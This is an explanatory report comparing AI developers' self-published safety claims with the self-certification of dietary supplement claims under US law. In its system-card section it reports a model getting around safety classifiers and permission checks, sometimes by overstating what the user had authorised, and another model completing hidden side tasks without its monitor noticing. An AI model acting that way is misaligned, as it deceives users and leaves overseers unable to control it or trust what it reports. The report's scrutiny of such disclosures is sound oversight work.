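# Self-certification of AI systems: when can developers' own safety disclosures be trusted?

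## What does it mean for an AI developer to certify its own system?

Under self-certification, the maker of a product declares that the product meets a standard and can sell or use it without anyone else's agreement. The companies that build the most capable AI models work this way. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, releases a new model, it publishes its own account of the model's abilities and dangers and its reasons for thinking the release acceptable. Developers began publishing these accounts voluntarily, but laws in California and the European Union now rely on them, so whether they are true matters much more than it used to.

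Other industries use third-party audits and pre-market review instead of relying on self-certification. In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the maker nor the government does the checking. A listed company, for example, writes its own accounts, but an outside accounting firm examines them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which independent experts with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and measure its practices against relevant standards. Pre-market review is stricter. A drug company writes up its own trials, but a public authority must approve the medicine before it may go on sale.

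| Regime | Who writes the claim | Who checks it | When | Who can stop the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The maker | The maker; outsiders if they choose to | The maker before release, outsiders usually after it | Before release, only the maker; afterwards a regulator or court, if the law allows |
| Third-party audit | The maker | A body that is neither the maker nor the government | Before release, after it, or at intervals | The maker, unless a law or a customer makes a favourable audit a condition |
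| Pre-market review | The maker | A public authority | Before release | The authority, by refusing or just by not deciding |

The maker writes the claim in every row of the table, but the rows differ in what happens if no official looks at the product. A self-certified product goes on sale anyway, while a new drug stays off the market.

Actual AI releases don't always fit the table neatly. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Although this closely resembled an audit, METR explains in a footnote to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The release was self-certified with some outside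 evidence, because Anthropic ran most of the card's tests in-house and made the launch decision itself, using outside testers' results as one input.

### What developers publish

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. The developer names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and commits to certain actions if a model reaches it. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-2, concerns a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.

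A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI announced in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it the same day, with stronger protections. In a framework, then, a developer asserts that it will take certain precautions if a model has certain capabilities.

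An AI developer that declares its model falls below a threshold usually wrote that threshold itself, unlike a toy manufacturer, which declares its product safe under European rules it did not write.

In a risk report, a developer estimates how much risk its models pose at a given date and argues for that estimate. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers all of its models as of 15 July and the precautions around them. In the company's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had shown risk to be below some level fixed in advance. They instead described the level of risk as they saw it, and judged the risk that a model would, on its own initiative, contribute significantly to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not completely negligible". An internal team and METR reviewed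 the draft, and both endorsed that conclusion while doubting some of the arguments for it.

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also uses it to explain whether the new model changes the conclusions of the latest risk report. Its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers topics from virology tests to the model's apparent welfare. OpenAI's cards have a similar core. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers internal deployment, safeguards, and capability assessments for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

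### Four kinds of claim in one system card

The claims in a 200-page document are better judged one by one than as a whole, because they differ in who could discover that they are wrong and in how they are likely to go wrong. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a convenient example because it is recent, though no longer Anthropic's newest. Both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is the public version, with extra safeguards, and Mythos is the version for vetted users, with looser safeguards.

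Outsiders can test some of the facts a developer discloses. Anthropic states that Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks the same request for compiled binaries, the machine-readable form that attackers more often have to work from. Anyone with an account can check this by trying both requests.

Public access to a model does not let outsiders check every result. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, built working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on a test using the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. A member of the public who tried to repeat the test on Fable 5.1 would trip the safeguards, and on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. Only people whom Anthropic has vetted could, in principle, repeat the test.

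Outsiders mostly don't retest AI systems, even when they could. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Small differences in set-up can change a score, so these gaps need not mean that anybody cheated, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test.

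When self-certification fails, the cause is typically honest error. OpenAI published its Astra card on 3 September 2026 and on 22 September revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because its staff had misconfigured the original runs. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publication because figures in it carried the wrong model's name. Lying about results this easy to test would be a foolish risk if anyone were likely to run the tests, but the figures from Reuel and colleagues suggest that such checks are less likely than they should be.

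Only insiders can check some of the facts a developer reports about its own system. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but checking that figure would require the company's internal logs. Its summary also omits the total number of monitored completions, so readers can't work out how many cases there were. If there were ten million completions, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost a thousand cases.

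The figure also counts only what the monitoring caught. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes LinuxArena, a test in which the model attempts a hidden side task while another model watches. Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed 13.9% of the time with extended reasoning on and 22% with it off. Those conditions are adversarial, unlike ordinary office use, so one can't simply use these rates to adjust the 0.01% upwards. But readers have no way of knowing how much the monitoring behind that figure missed.

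OpenAI's Astra card contains the same type of claim. It reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which nobody outside OpenAI has.

A developer could lie here with the least risk of being caught, because nearly everyone able to contradict it works for it. There is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI invented these numbers, but honest mistakes are hard to spot for the same reason. The day after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had credited to the new model but that came from an older one. It is hard to see how an outside reader could have noticed the error.

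**Judgements.** Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, as "low rather than very low". The card's summary does not attach a probability to either term. The company says it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, though it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low". The rating therefore reflects how confident Anthropic's staff feel as well as what they measured.

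Competent people can disagree about the same evidence. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators, who had seen a private version of the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards at length, assessed the next release in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He accepted Anthropic's conclusion on biological weapons and, tentatively, its "low" for misalignment, but rejected its decision that the model fell short of the threshold for automated research. He describes the general method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he grants that the resulting decisions are good most of the time.

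A developer's judgement can be sincere but mistaken. A more awkward failure is omission, where each published sentence is accurate but the reader still comes away with the wrong picture. The August report may be an example. Anthropic treats a sustained doubling of its pace of research, attributable to AI, as a sign of the "dramatic acceleration" its framework is meant to catch. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

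The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold, which is what someone monitoring the threshold would most want to know.

Omission is hard to fix by bringing in one outside evaluator, because the evaluator may not be free to publish what it learns. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern, but the public still has to take the conclusions largely on trust.

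Some of a developer's safety disclosures are promises. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic commits to evaluate its models regularly against catastrophic-risk thresholds and to publish the findings. Such a commitment is neither true nor false on the day it is published. A developer may make it sincerely and drop it a year later under commercial pressure. No inspection at the time of release could have found that failure, so someone has to check later whether the developer kept its promise.

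Vague wording makes a commitment hard to check. "Regularly", for example, sets no date. In the same card, Anthropic "expects" to keep publishing observations about research automation and plans to open Mythos 5.1 to vetted security professionals "in the near future". It would be difficult to show that a company had broken either of these. The developer also owns the framework, so it can amend a commitment that has become inconvenient instead of breaking it.

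### Why governments accept it

One argument for self-certification is that developers know much about their frontier models that nobody else does. CoBench, one of Anthropic's tests for whether AI could replace its researchers, gives a model the company's codebase, logs and internal messages from a past moment and asks it to diagnose problems that Anthropic's engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. No ministry could build this test, because it relies on Anthropic's internal records. Even Brundage and colleagues, who argue for outside scrutiny, do not want to rely entirely on governments to have the necessary "technical expertise, capacity, and agility".

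Self-certification is also fast, and it is cheap for the state because the developer pays for the testing. Anthropic published the cards for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. By 9 November it had announced its next models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The gaps were nine to twelve weeks. At that pace, a regulator that took six months to approve a model would still be examining it when the developer had two newer ones ready.

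Self-certification also lets developers adapt their tests. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It also plans to drop a test about evading DNA-synthesis screening, because it now doubts that the results indicate whether the designs would work biologically. If a statute had required those tests, developers would still have to run them.

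That last advantage also carries a risk, which is probably central to the argument. A developer who can retire an uninformative test can also retire one that has started to give unwelcome results, and outsiders may not be able to tell which has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that it was less confident than in earlier reports, partly because its most concrete tests no longer distinguished between models. But as developers drop measurements, they rely more on judgement, which is much harder for outsiders to evaluate.

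Brundage and colleagues think the public is right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how the practice has gone in other industries. AI developers' own record is too short to show whether this distrust is deserved. As of October 2025, Bowman and colleagues knew of no other frontier developer that had published a full argument of the kind they released.

Dietary supplements offer a much longer record of self-certification than AI does. Since 1994, US law has let supplement makers print claims such as "supports immunity" on a bottle without anyone's approval, though they are supposed to hold evidence for those claims. Thousands of firms have made claims under this rule, which is much like the one AI developers now work under. Regulators and independent laboratories have checked some of these products, so we can compare what the makers declared with what was in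 the bottle.

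## How does US law let supplement makers vouch for their own claims?

Before 1994, a company that printed "supports immunity" on a bottle of capsules risked having them regulated as a drug. US law classifies a product partly by what its seller intends it to do, and the label is evidence of that intention. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, any product other than food that is meant to affect the structure or a function of the body is a drug, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to approve a drug before anyone may sell it. A cereal company could say that fibre keeps the bowels regular, but the Congressional Research Service explains that the exemption for food did not cover supplements, so a company selling fibre in capsules could not safely say the same until Congress changed the law.

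The FDA was even stricter about disease claims. Until 1984 it treated a food as a drug if its label promised to lower the risk of a disease. Kellogg then advertised that the fibre in its cereal helped to reduce the risk of several cancers, and the FDA let the claim stand because the National Cancer Institute and the Federal Trade Commission had endorsed it. In 1990 Congress created a legal category for such statements, called health claims. A food maker could link a nutrient to a lower risk of disease only after the FDA had authorised the claim in a regulation, based on "significant scientific agreement" among experts. Congress let the FDA choose the standard for supplements, and the FDA chose the same one.

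The FDA has authorised only twelve health claims under that test, which suggests why supplement makers feared it. They and health-food shops told customers that the government wanted to take away their vitamins and urged them to write to Congress. One television advertisement showed federal agents raiding the actor Mel Gibson's house over a bottle of vitamin C. Senators Orrin Hatch, a Republican from Utah, and Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, championed the industry's cause.

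The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 gave supplement makers most of what they wanted. They may now print structure/function claims, which describe an effect on the body's normal structure or function, without prior approval. They must hold evidence for each claim, notify the FDA that they are making it and print a disclaimer, and they may not claim to treat, prevent or cure a disease. The FDA can still act against a false claim, but it has to prove that the claim is false.

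### From the evidence to the bottle

A company that wants to sell vitamin C and zinc capsules labelled "supports immunity" must have substantiation before it prints the label, meaning evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading. According to *Dietary Supplements* (2012), a report by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department, the FDA looks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". It considers the best evidence to be a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial that tests the product, or a similar dose of its active ingredients, in people like those who will buy it. The company should count unfavourable studies as well as favourable ones. Animal studies and testimonials may not be enough by themselves.

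The FDA also expects evidence for each way a buyer could interpret the claim. A study showing that a supplement's main ingredient briefly speeds up metabolism does not support a claim to "promote weight loss", because the participants may not have lost any weight.

The FDA's guidance on substantiating claims is sensible, but companies don't have to follow it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency has never specified what type and quality of evidence a structure/function claim needs. Companies therefore decide for themselves whether their evidence is good enough.

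The label must then carry a disclaimer, in bold type, that the FDA has not evaluated the statement and that the product is not intended to "diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any ...". The wording is the same no matter how much evidence the company has for its claim.

Finally, the company must notify the FDA no later than 30 days after the capsules first go on sale. The FDA's *Notifications for Structure/Function and Related Claims in Dietary Supplement Labeling* sets out the steps. The company gives its name and address, the text of the claim, the ingredient and the product. A responsible person signs to certify that the notice is complete and accurate and that the firm has evidence for the claim. This is an attestation in the strict sense, but it covers only the existence of evidence. The signer doesn't have to attach the studies, summarise them or say how many there are.

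FDA staff usually take up to a month to review a notice. If they object, typically because the wording suggests a disease claim, they send what the FDA calls a "courtesy letter", which the company need not answer. If they have no objection, they generally send nothing, and the FDA warns companies not to treat its silence as a finding that the product complies with other legal requirements. The agency posts notices in a public docket 60 to 90 days after review. A company that files on the last permitted day could have been selling the product for two months before the FDA finishes its review, and for four or five months before the public can see the notice.

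### What the FDA can't do

The FDA cannot approve or reject a claim such as "supports immunity" before a supplement goes on sale, and it cannot make the company hand over its evidence afterwards. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that this left the agency with "limited authority to enforce the substantiation requirement", and recommended that the FDA ask Congress for explicit power to review the evidence. The FDA replied that it would consider the recommendation.

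Under the 1994 Act, the FDA has a signed statement that the maker keeps a file of evidence for its claim, but it has no right to see that file. This is a more serious gap than the lack of prior approval, because a regulator can do without approval if it can ask for the evidence whenever a claim looks doubtful.

The agency also has no complete list of the products on the market. Makers don't have to register their products, and the 30-day notices cover only those that carry claims of this type. The inspector general found that nobody knew how many makers failed to send the notices. By the usual figures, the market has grown from 4,000 products in 1994 to about 100,000, but the second number has to be an estimate because no complete list exists.

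The FDA also learns about supplements from complaints and reports of harm, inspections of factories and imports, and internet searches for offending products, though as of 2012 it did not survey what shops were selling. If it finds a label with a disease claim, it can treat the product as an unapproved drug. It may then send a warning letter, seize the goods, ask a court to stop sales or seek a criminal prosecution.

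An official can spot a disease claim just by reading the label, but showing that a structure/function claim is unsupported takes evidence that the company may keep to itself. The FDA can therefore police the wording of claims much more easily than their truth, and makers write their labels with this in mind.

### The line between "supports immunity" and a disease claim

In the official examples given by the HHS Office of Inspector General, a supplement may claim to "support immunity", but not to "boost the immune system against colds and flu", because colds and flu are diseases. It may claim that it "curbs appetite to help with weight loss", but not that it will "aid weight loss to treat obesity". A statement that mentions only a symptom can also be a disease claim. "Relieves bronchospasms" is one, because bronchospasms are a symptom of asthma.

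Health claims fall between these two categories, so a maker can describe the same supposed benefit in three ways. The first two wordings below come from the Congressional Research Service, and the third applies the same rule.

| Wording on the label | Legal category | What the maker needs first |
|---|---|---|
| "Builds stronger bones" | Structure/function claim | Its own evidence, which it keeps |
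| "Reduces the risk of osteoporosis" | Health claim | An FDA regulation authorising the claim, based on significant scientific agreement |
| "Treats osteoporosis" | Disease claim, which makes the product a drug | FDA approval, based on substantial evidence that the product is safe and works |

The first two lines probably mean much the same to a shopper, but they are very different for the maker. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a maker may choose the first because the evidence is too weak for a health claim, or because it doesn't want to wait for the FDA's decision. For example, none of the twelve authorised health claims concerns immunity, and FDA rules expressly forbid a health claim linking zinc to immune function in the elderly. A company selling zinc therefore has an obvious reason to write only "supports immunity".

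The FDA also has no fixed test for when a label implies a health claim, and considers the whole label case by case. A picture of a heart, for instance, may count as a claim about heart disease on one product and not on another. A company can therefore break the rules without meaning to, or deliberately use a picture to suggest a claim it may not write.

Critics of structure/function claims argue that buyers read them as the disease claims the law forbids, and most people probably do take "supports immunity" to mean fewer colds. The FDA's guidance asks makers to substantiate every possible interpretation of a claim, even though the law bars them from printing the interpretation buyers care about most.

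The vague claims that US law regulates most lightly are also the hardest to disprove. A researcher could test "boosts the immune system against colds and flu" by giving some people the capsules and others a placebo, then counting the colds. It isn't clear what to count for "supports immunity". The maker could cite a small change in one type of blood cell, and a sceptic would struggle to show that this wasn't support.

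### The case for leaving makers alone

Defenders of the 1994 Act talk mainly about freedom. *Senator Durbin's mandatory listing proposal is anti-MAHA—not pro-health* (2026), an opinion piece on the trade news site NutraIngredients, argues that government should widen access to preventive and wellness products and not "treat citizens as incapable of making informed decisions about their health". It associates the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) movement with choice, innovation and personal responsibility.

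In July 2026 the American College of Physicians proposed that supplements should need approval before sale. Stern (2026), in *‘Not prescription drugs’*, reports that the leading trade associations rejected the idea. Jeff Ventura, a spokesman for one of them, objected that vitamins, minerals and botanicals are not prescription drugs.

Daniel Fabricant, who heads the Natural Products Association, another trade group, argues that the law already gives the FDA a comprehensive, risk-based framework. His association points to manufacturing standards, labelling rules, reports of harm and notices about new ingredients. It says the FDA should use those powers against bad actors, because new duties would fall on companies that already obey the law and discourage them from investing in new products.

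The cost argument is strong for old, familiar ingredients. A drug company pays for trials because a patent lets it recover the money. No single seller of vitamin C could recover the cost of a trial, since every competitor would benefit from the result. A rule demanding drug-style trials might therefore remove many harmless products without producing much new knowledge. Approving 100,000 products one by one would also overwhelm the FDA.

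The argument from informed choice is weaker, because a buyer cannot find out from the label, the public docket or the FDA whether a claim has good evidence behind it. Representative Maxine Dexter, a Democrat and physician, said she had seen "countless patients assume these products are vetted for safety" (Office of Rep. Maxine Dexter, *Dexter Introduces Bill to Bring Transparency to Multi-Billion Dollar Supplement Industry*, 2026).

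None of these arguments is a good reason to deny the FDA access to a company's evidence. A company that has already gathered the studies, as the law requires, could send them on request at very little cost, and its product would stay on sale in the meantime.

### Moving the disclaimer

Since the FDA does not vet the claims, the disclaimer is the buyer's main warning. But a buyer who reads it on a bottle that "supports immunity" learns only that the FDA hasn't evaluated that claim, and nothing about the evidence. Disclaimers on health claims can be more informative. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the FDA had violated a supplement maker's right to free speech by refusing some health claims outright when a disclaimer might have dealt with its concerns. The FDA now permits some weakly supported health claims if they carry wording that reflects the evidence. For example, a maker may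 say that green tea may reduce the risk of breast or prostate cancer if it adds that the FDA has found "very little scientific evidence for this claim".

Recent debate has been about where on the label this disclaimer must go. An FDA regulation requires it on each panel, or side, of the label that carries a structure/function claim. Most makers put the claim on the front with an asterisk and the disclaimer on the side or back. On 11 December 2025, the FDA announced in its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* that it would not enforce the "each panel" requirement and would probably propose a rule to remove it. The FDA said the requirement clutters labels and adds unnecessary cost, and acknowledged that it had "rarely, if ever" enforced it. Makers must still print the disclaimer somewhere on the label and link each claim to it.

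Trade groups had asked for this and welcomed it. McEvoy (2025) reports in *FDA issues letter to industry explaining DHSEA disclaimer use for labels* that they had complained, among other things, that the requirement encouraged lawsuits. Private plaintiffs had been suing companies under state law for leaving the disclaimer off the front.

On 6 May 2026 the Council for Responsible Nutrition (2026), a leading trade association, petitioned the FDA to go further and amend the regulation so that one boxed disclaimer on one panel is enough. It asked the agency to use a faster procedure than ordinary rulemaking, and to declare that the change applies to past labels and overrides private lawsuits about them.

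The petition argues that an asterisk makes the disclaimer "appear" on the front panel by alerting shoppers to it, and cites a 2024 appeals court ruling that an asterisk puts consumers on notice of a qualification. That is a fair point about whether shoppers are misled, but less convincing as a reading of the regulation's phrase "each panel". The petition concedes in a footnote that the FDA wrote of keeping the disclaimer in the "same field of vision" when it issued the rule in 1997.

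The petition relies most heavily on history. Nearly the whole industry has used the asterisk for more than 25 years, and the Council says the FDA never objected in inspections, import checks or letters. The Council infers that the practice was always lawful and that the December letter confirms this. But the FDA described its decision as "enforcement discretion", which means choosing not to enforce a rule that still applies.

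Shoppers will probably notice little difference, because most labels already look this way. The industry's reasoning is more troubling, because the FDA left a requirement unenforced for a generation and the industry now cites that inaction as proof that the requirement never existed. The private lawsuits that the petition would block were the only serious attempt to enforce it.

No new rule on the disclaimer appears to have followed. The federal government published its list of planned regulations on 3 July 2026, and *2026 Regulatory Agenda Released* (2026), a summary by the law firm Keller and Heckman, mentions no such rule. It does mention a plan to make companies notify the FDA when they decide for themselves that a food ingredient is safe, which would tighten a different form of self-certification.

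### A list of what is on sale

Senator Dick Durbin has tried three times to give the FDA a list of the supplements on the market. His bills of 2022 and 2024 failed. He introduced the third, the U.S. Senate's *Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026* (2026), on 15 January, and Representative Dexter introduced a companion bill in the House on 20 April.

Under the Senate bill, a company would send the FDA each product's name, label, ingredients, directions, warnings and health-related claims. It would have 18 months to list products already on sale and would have to list new ones when they reached the market. The FDA would put most of this information in a searchable public database within two years. The exact amounts in proprietary blends would stay secret.

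Under the bill, the FDA would check only that the company had filled in every field, and the bill expressly gives the agency no power to require approval before sale. Companies wouldn't have to submit evidence for their claims, so the FDA would know which products claim to support immunity but not on what basis. From 2027 the bill would authorise about $6.6 million a year for the work, or roughly $66 for each of an estimated 100,000 products.

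Even so, the industry is divided. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the trade association behind the disclaimer petition, supports the bill but opposed the 2024 version. Its *CRN-Backed Product Listing Proposal Reintroduced* (2026) describes a campaign for a registry going back more than a decade. NutraIngredients' *Sen. Durbin reintroduces Dietary Supplement Listing Act again* (2026) reports that the council changed its position after Durbin dropped a requirement to list every marketing claim on a company's website and added protection for confidential information. Without that requirement, the register would leave out claims a company makes only online.

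Fabricant's association calls the bill a "Trojan Horse" that would give officials new leverage over lawful products, and says the FDA can already get labels easily. The American Herbal Products Association doesn't oppose listing in principle but doubts that it would help against the worst offenders, who sell products spiked with undeclared drugs. Those sellers are unlikely to describe their products accurately on a government form.

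That objection is partly right, since a list can't show what is in a capsule. But the bill would make any unlisted supplement "misbranded", and so illegal to sell. The FDA could then act against the seller without first proving anything about the contents. A seller who registered a spiked product would at least have given the agency a name and address.

Durbin's office cites figures on harm to argue for a list. The FDA received more than 2,000 reports of adverse events linked to supplements in 2023, but it estimates that around 50,000 occur each year, most of them unreported. These figures don't show how many of the events a list would have prevented.

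The bill had no Republican cosponsor when Durbin introduced it, and NutraIngredients' *Mid-year 2026* (2026) found it still in committee in July. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Stern (2026), in *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms*, says mandatory listing could be a point of contention in the new Congress, which convenes in January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will lapse, and someone else will have to introduce the next one because Durbin retires that month.

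## What was found when supplement claims and contents were checked?

The FDA can't make a supplement company produce the evidence behind a claim, but officials can ask for it. Staff at the HHS Office of Inspector General did so for their 2012 report. They bought 127 supplements with structure/function claims on their labels, 67 for immune support and 60 for weight loss. About half came from shops in five large cities and the rest from websites. The staff chose products to cover many brands and a variety of claims, not to find offenders. The sample included 378 claims, a median of three per product.

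The investigators picked the products by judgement because nobody has a complete list from which to draw a random sample. As they acknowledged, their results cover these 127 products and can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole market.

They dropped eight products whose makers were abroad or impossible to reach, and asked for the evidence behind the other 119. Of the 104 companies, 66 sent a total of 1,624 documents, covering 72 products. They received nothing for the other 47 products. The companies had no duty to reply, so those that didn't may have had no evidence or may just have been cautious about legal risk. Companies with good evidence were probably more willing to share it, which would make these documents better than average, though a firm that had paid for its own trial might have wanted to keep it secret.

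### What was in the files

Only 557 of the documents, or 34%, were studies of humans, which the FDA recommends as the main basis for a claim. Another 56% were what the FDA calls background information, such as animal studies, test-tube experiments and review articles. The other 166 documents didn't count as evidence of any kind. One company sent a 30-year-old handwritten college term paper. Others sent press releases, advertisements or links to Wikipedia.

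These companies chose to send this material to federal investigators, which suggests ignorance more than fraud. The investigators thought some makers might not know the FDA's guidance or might have done only cursory research. Such a company could sincerely attest that it has evidence for its claim.

None of the 557 human studies met all four of the FDA's criteria. The criteria are whether the evidence addresses what the claim means, how directly it relates to the claim, how good it is, and whether it reflects all the available research. A single study can hardly meet the last one, so this result sounds worse than it is, and the results for each criterion are more informative.

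Only 2% of the human studies, or about eleven, tested the product itself. The rest tested an ingredient, possibly in a different form or dose. One maker claimed that its green tea extract burned fat and cited a study of people who drank brewed green tea. The FDA would accept a study that used a similar dose of the same ingredient, but many formulas were proprietary and the labels didn't always give the dose. So neither the investigators nor a shopper could tell how many of the other 98% were relevant.

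The studies were of mixed quality. About 15% were randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials, the type the FDA prefers. Nearly half studied people, such as elderly women with diabetes, who were unlike the likely buyers. The median study had 27 participants for weight-loss products and 40 for immune products. Studies that small can easily miss a modest effect or exaggerate one.

A third of the studies were about diseases. Makers are not allowed to print claims about diseases, so they were using evidence for those claims to support the vaguer ones they are allowed to print.

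The investigators found that 96% of the human studies favoured the claim. Only 20 studies contradicted it, yet staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told the investigators that a large body of research contradicts existing structure/function claims. The report offers three possible explanations: makers hadn't considered the contrary research, they had selected favourable studies, or no contrary research existed for these claims. The third is hard to reconcile with what the NIH staff said, at least across the whole sample. This is a problem for any regulator who judges a claim from the maker's file, because every study in it may be genuine even if contrary studies were left out. Someone has to search the literature independently to find what is missing.

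### Missing notices and illegal labels

The investigators also asked the FDA for the notices that makers must file about their claims. The agency could find them for only 21 of the 127 products. This doesn't prove that the other makers broke the law, because the FDA couldn't tell whether a missing notice had never been filed or just couldn't be found. Staff couldn't search the scanned notices by keyword, the paper copies were kept in several places and filed by date, and some letters almost a year old had not been scanned.

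Seventeen of the 21 notices lacked required information, and eleven listed claims that didn't match the label. Nine had gone into the FDA's files without the attestation that the company had evidence for its claims.

Nine products, or 7%, had no disclaimer on the label. The report counts 26 products, or 20%, with forbidden disease claims, but its appendix lists 28 (17 immune products and 11 weight-loss products). The claims included "a cure for every ailment" on one label and a recommendation of "aggressive nutritional support" for cancer and HIV on another.

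Anyone could have caught these disease claims by reading the label, but the FDA did not survey shops and made only limited checks online, so companies had little reason to expect trouble. More encouragingly, most companies printed the disclaimer even though the FDA did little checking, perhaps because it costs almost nothing and shoppers tend to ignore it.

The report's title, *Structure/Function Claims Fail to Meet Federal Requirements*, is accurate for the notices, disclaimers and disease claims but overstates the findings on the evidence files. The FDA's guidance on evidence is not binding, and the investigators did not judge whether any claim had adequate support.

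### What was in the bottles

The inspector general's staff read documents and labels but did not test the products. Laboratories can test them, and a statement such as "3 mg of melatonin" is much easier to check than one such as "supports immunity".

Melatonin is a hormone that people take to help them sleep. In *Quantity of Melatonin and CBD in Melatonin Gummies Sold in the US*, Cohen, Avula and Wang (2023) started with 30 brands of gummies that had entered an NIH database of supplement labels in 2021, and were able to analyse 25. Only three contained an amount of melatonin within 10% of what the label stated. One contained no melatonin but did contain 31.3 mg of cannabidiol (CBD), a compound from cannabis. The others contained between 74% and 347% of the stated amount of melatonin. The consumer group CSPI points out that the researchers tested only one sample per brand, so other samples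 might have given different results.

The industry replied within days. The Council for Responsible Nutrition's *JAMA Research Letter Raises False Alarm Over Levels of Melatonin in Gummies* (2023) objected that the 10% margin is a standard for drugs. A supplement must contain at least the labelled amount until the end of its shelf life, so makers add extra to allow for decay.

Adding extra melatonin to offset losses on the shelf is a good explanation for many of the gummies, since most contained between 14% and 70% more than the label stated. It doesn't explain the products that contained less. Popular Science's *That melatonin gummy might be stronger than you need* reports four of these, including the one with no melatonin, so about one in six products failed the industry's own standard. It also seems unlikely that any gummy needs more than three times the labelled dose to offset shelf losses.

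FDA researchers then ran a larger test, on 110 melatonin products marketed for children. The published paper, *A Survey of Melatonin in Dietary Supplement Products* (2024), reported contents from 0% to 667% of the labelled amount but did not name the products. The Washington Post obtained the names through a freedom of information request. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Melatonin doses can vary from what’s on the label. Here’s how much* (2025) gives the breakdown:

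- 55 products contained between 76% and 126% of the labelled amount, which the researchers treated as meeting the label's claim.
- 20 contained less than that.
- 35 contained more.

Half of the products failed even with a margin more than twice as wide as Cohen's. Makers adding extra can't explain the 20 weak products.

The product at 667% was a children's sleep aid from Creekside Natural Therapeutics. It contained 3.33 mg of melatonin per serving instead of the 0.5 mg on the label. A managing partner called the result "a surprise and a disappointment", and the company withdrew the product and dropped the contract manufacturer that made it. Creekside's label stated a dose that another firm had measured out, and Creekside apparently learned of the error from the government's test. An FDA spokesperson didn't say whether the agency had contacted any of the companies.

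Some supplement makers knowingly leave drugs off their labels. In *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018) analysed FDA warnings from 2007 to 2016 and counted 776 cases of supplements that contained unapproved drugs. In 97.6% of them, the label did not mention the drug. Most of the sexual-enhancement products contained sildenafil, the active ingredient in Viagra, or a chemical relative. Of the 317 weight-loss products, 269 contained sibutramine, a drug that left the US market in 2010 because of its heart risks.

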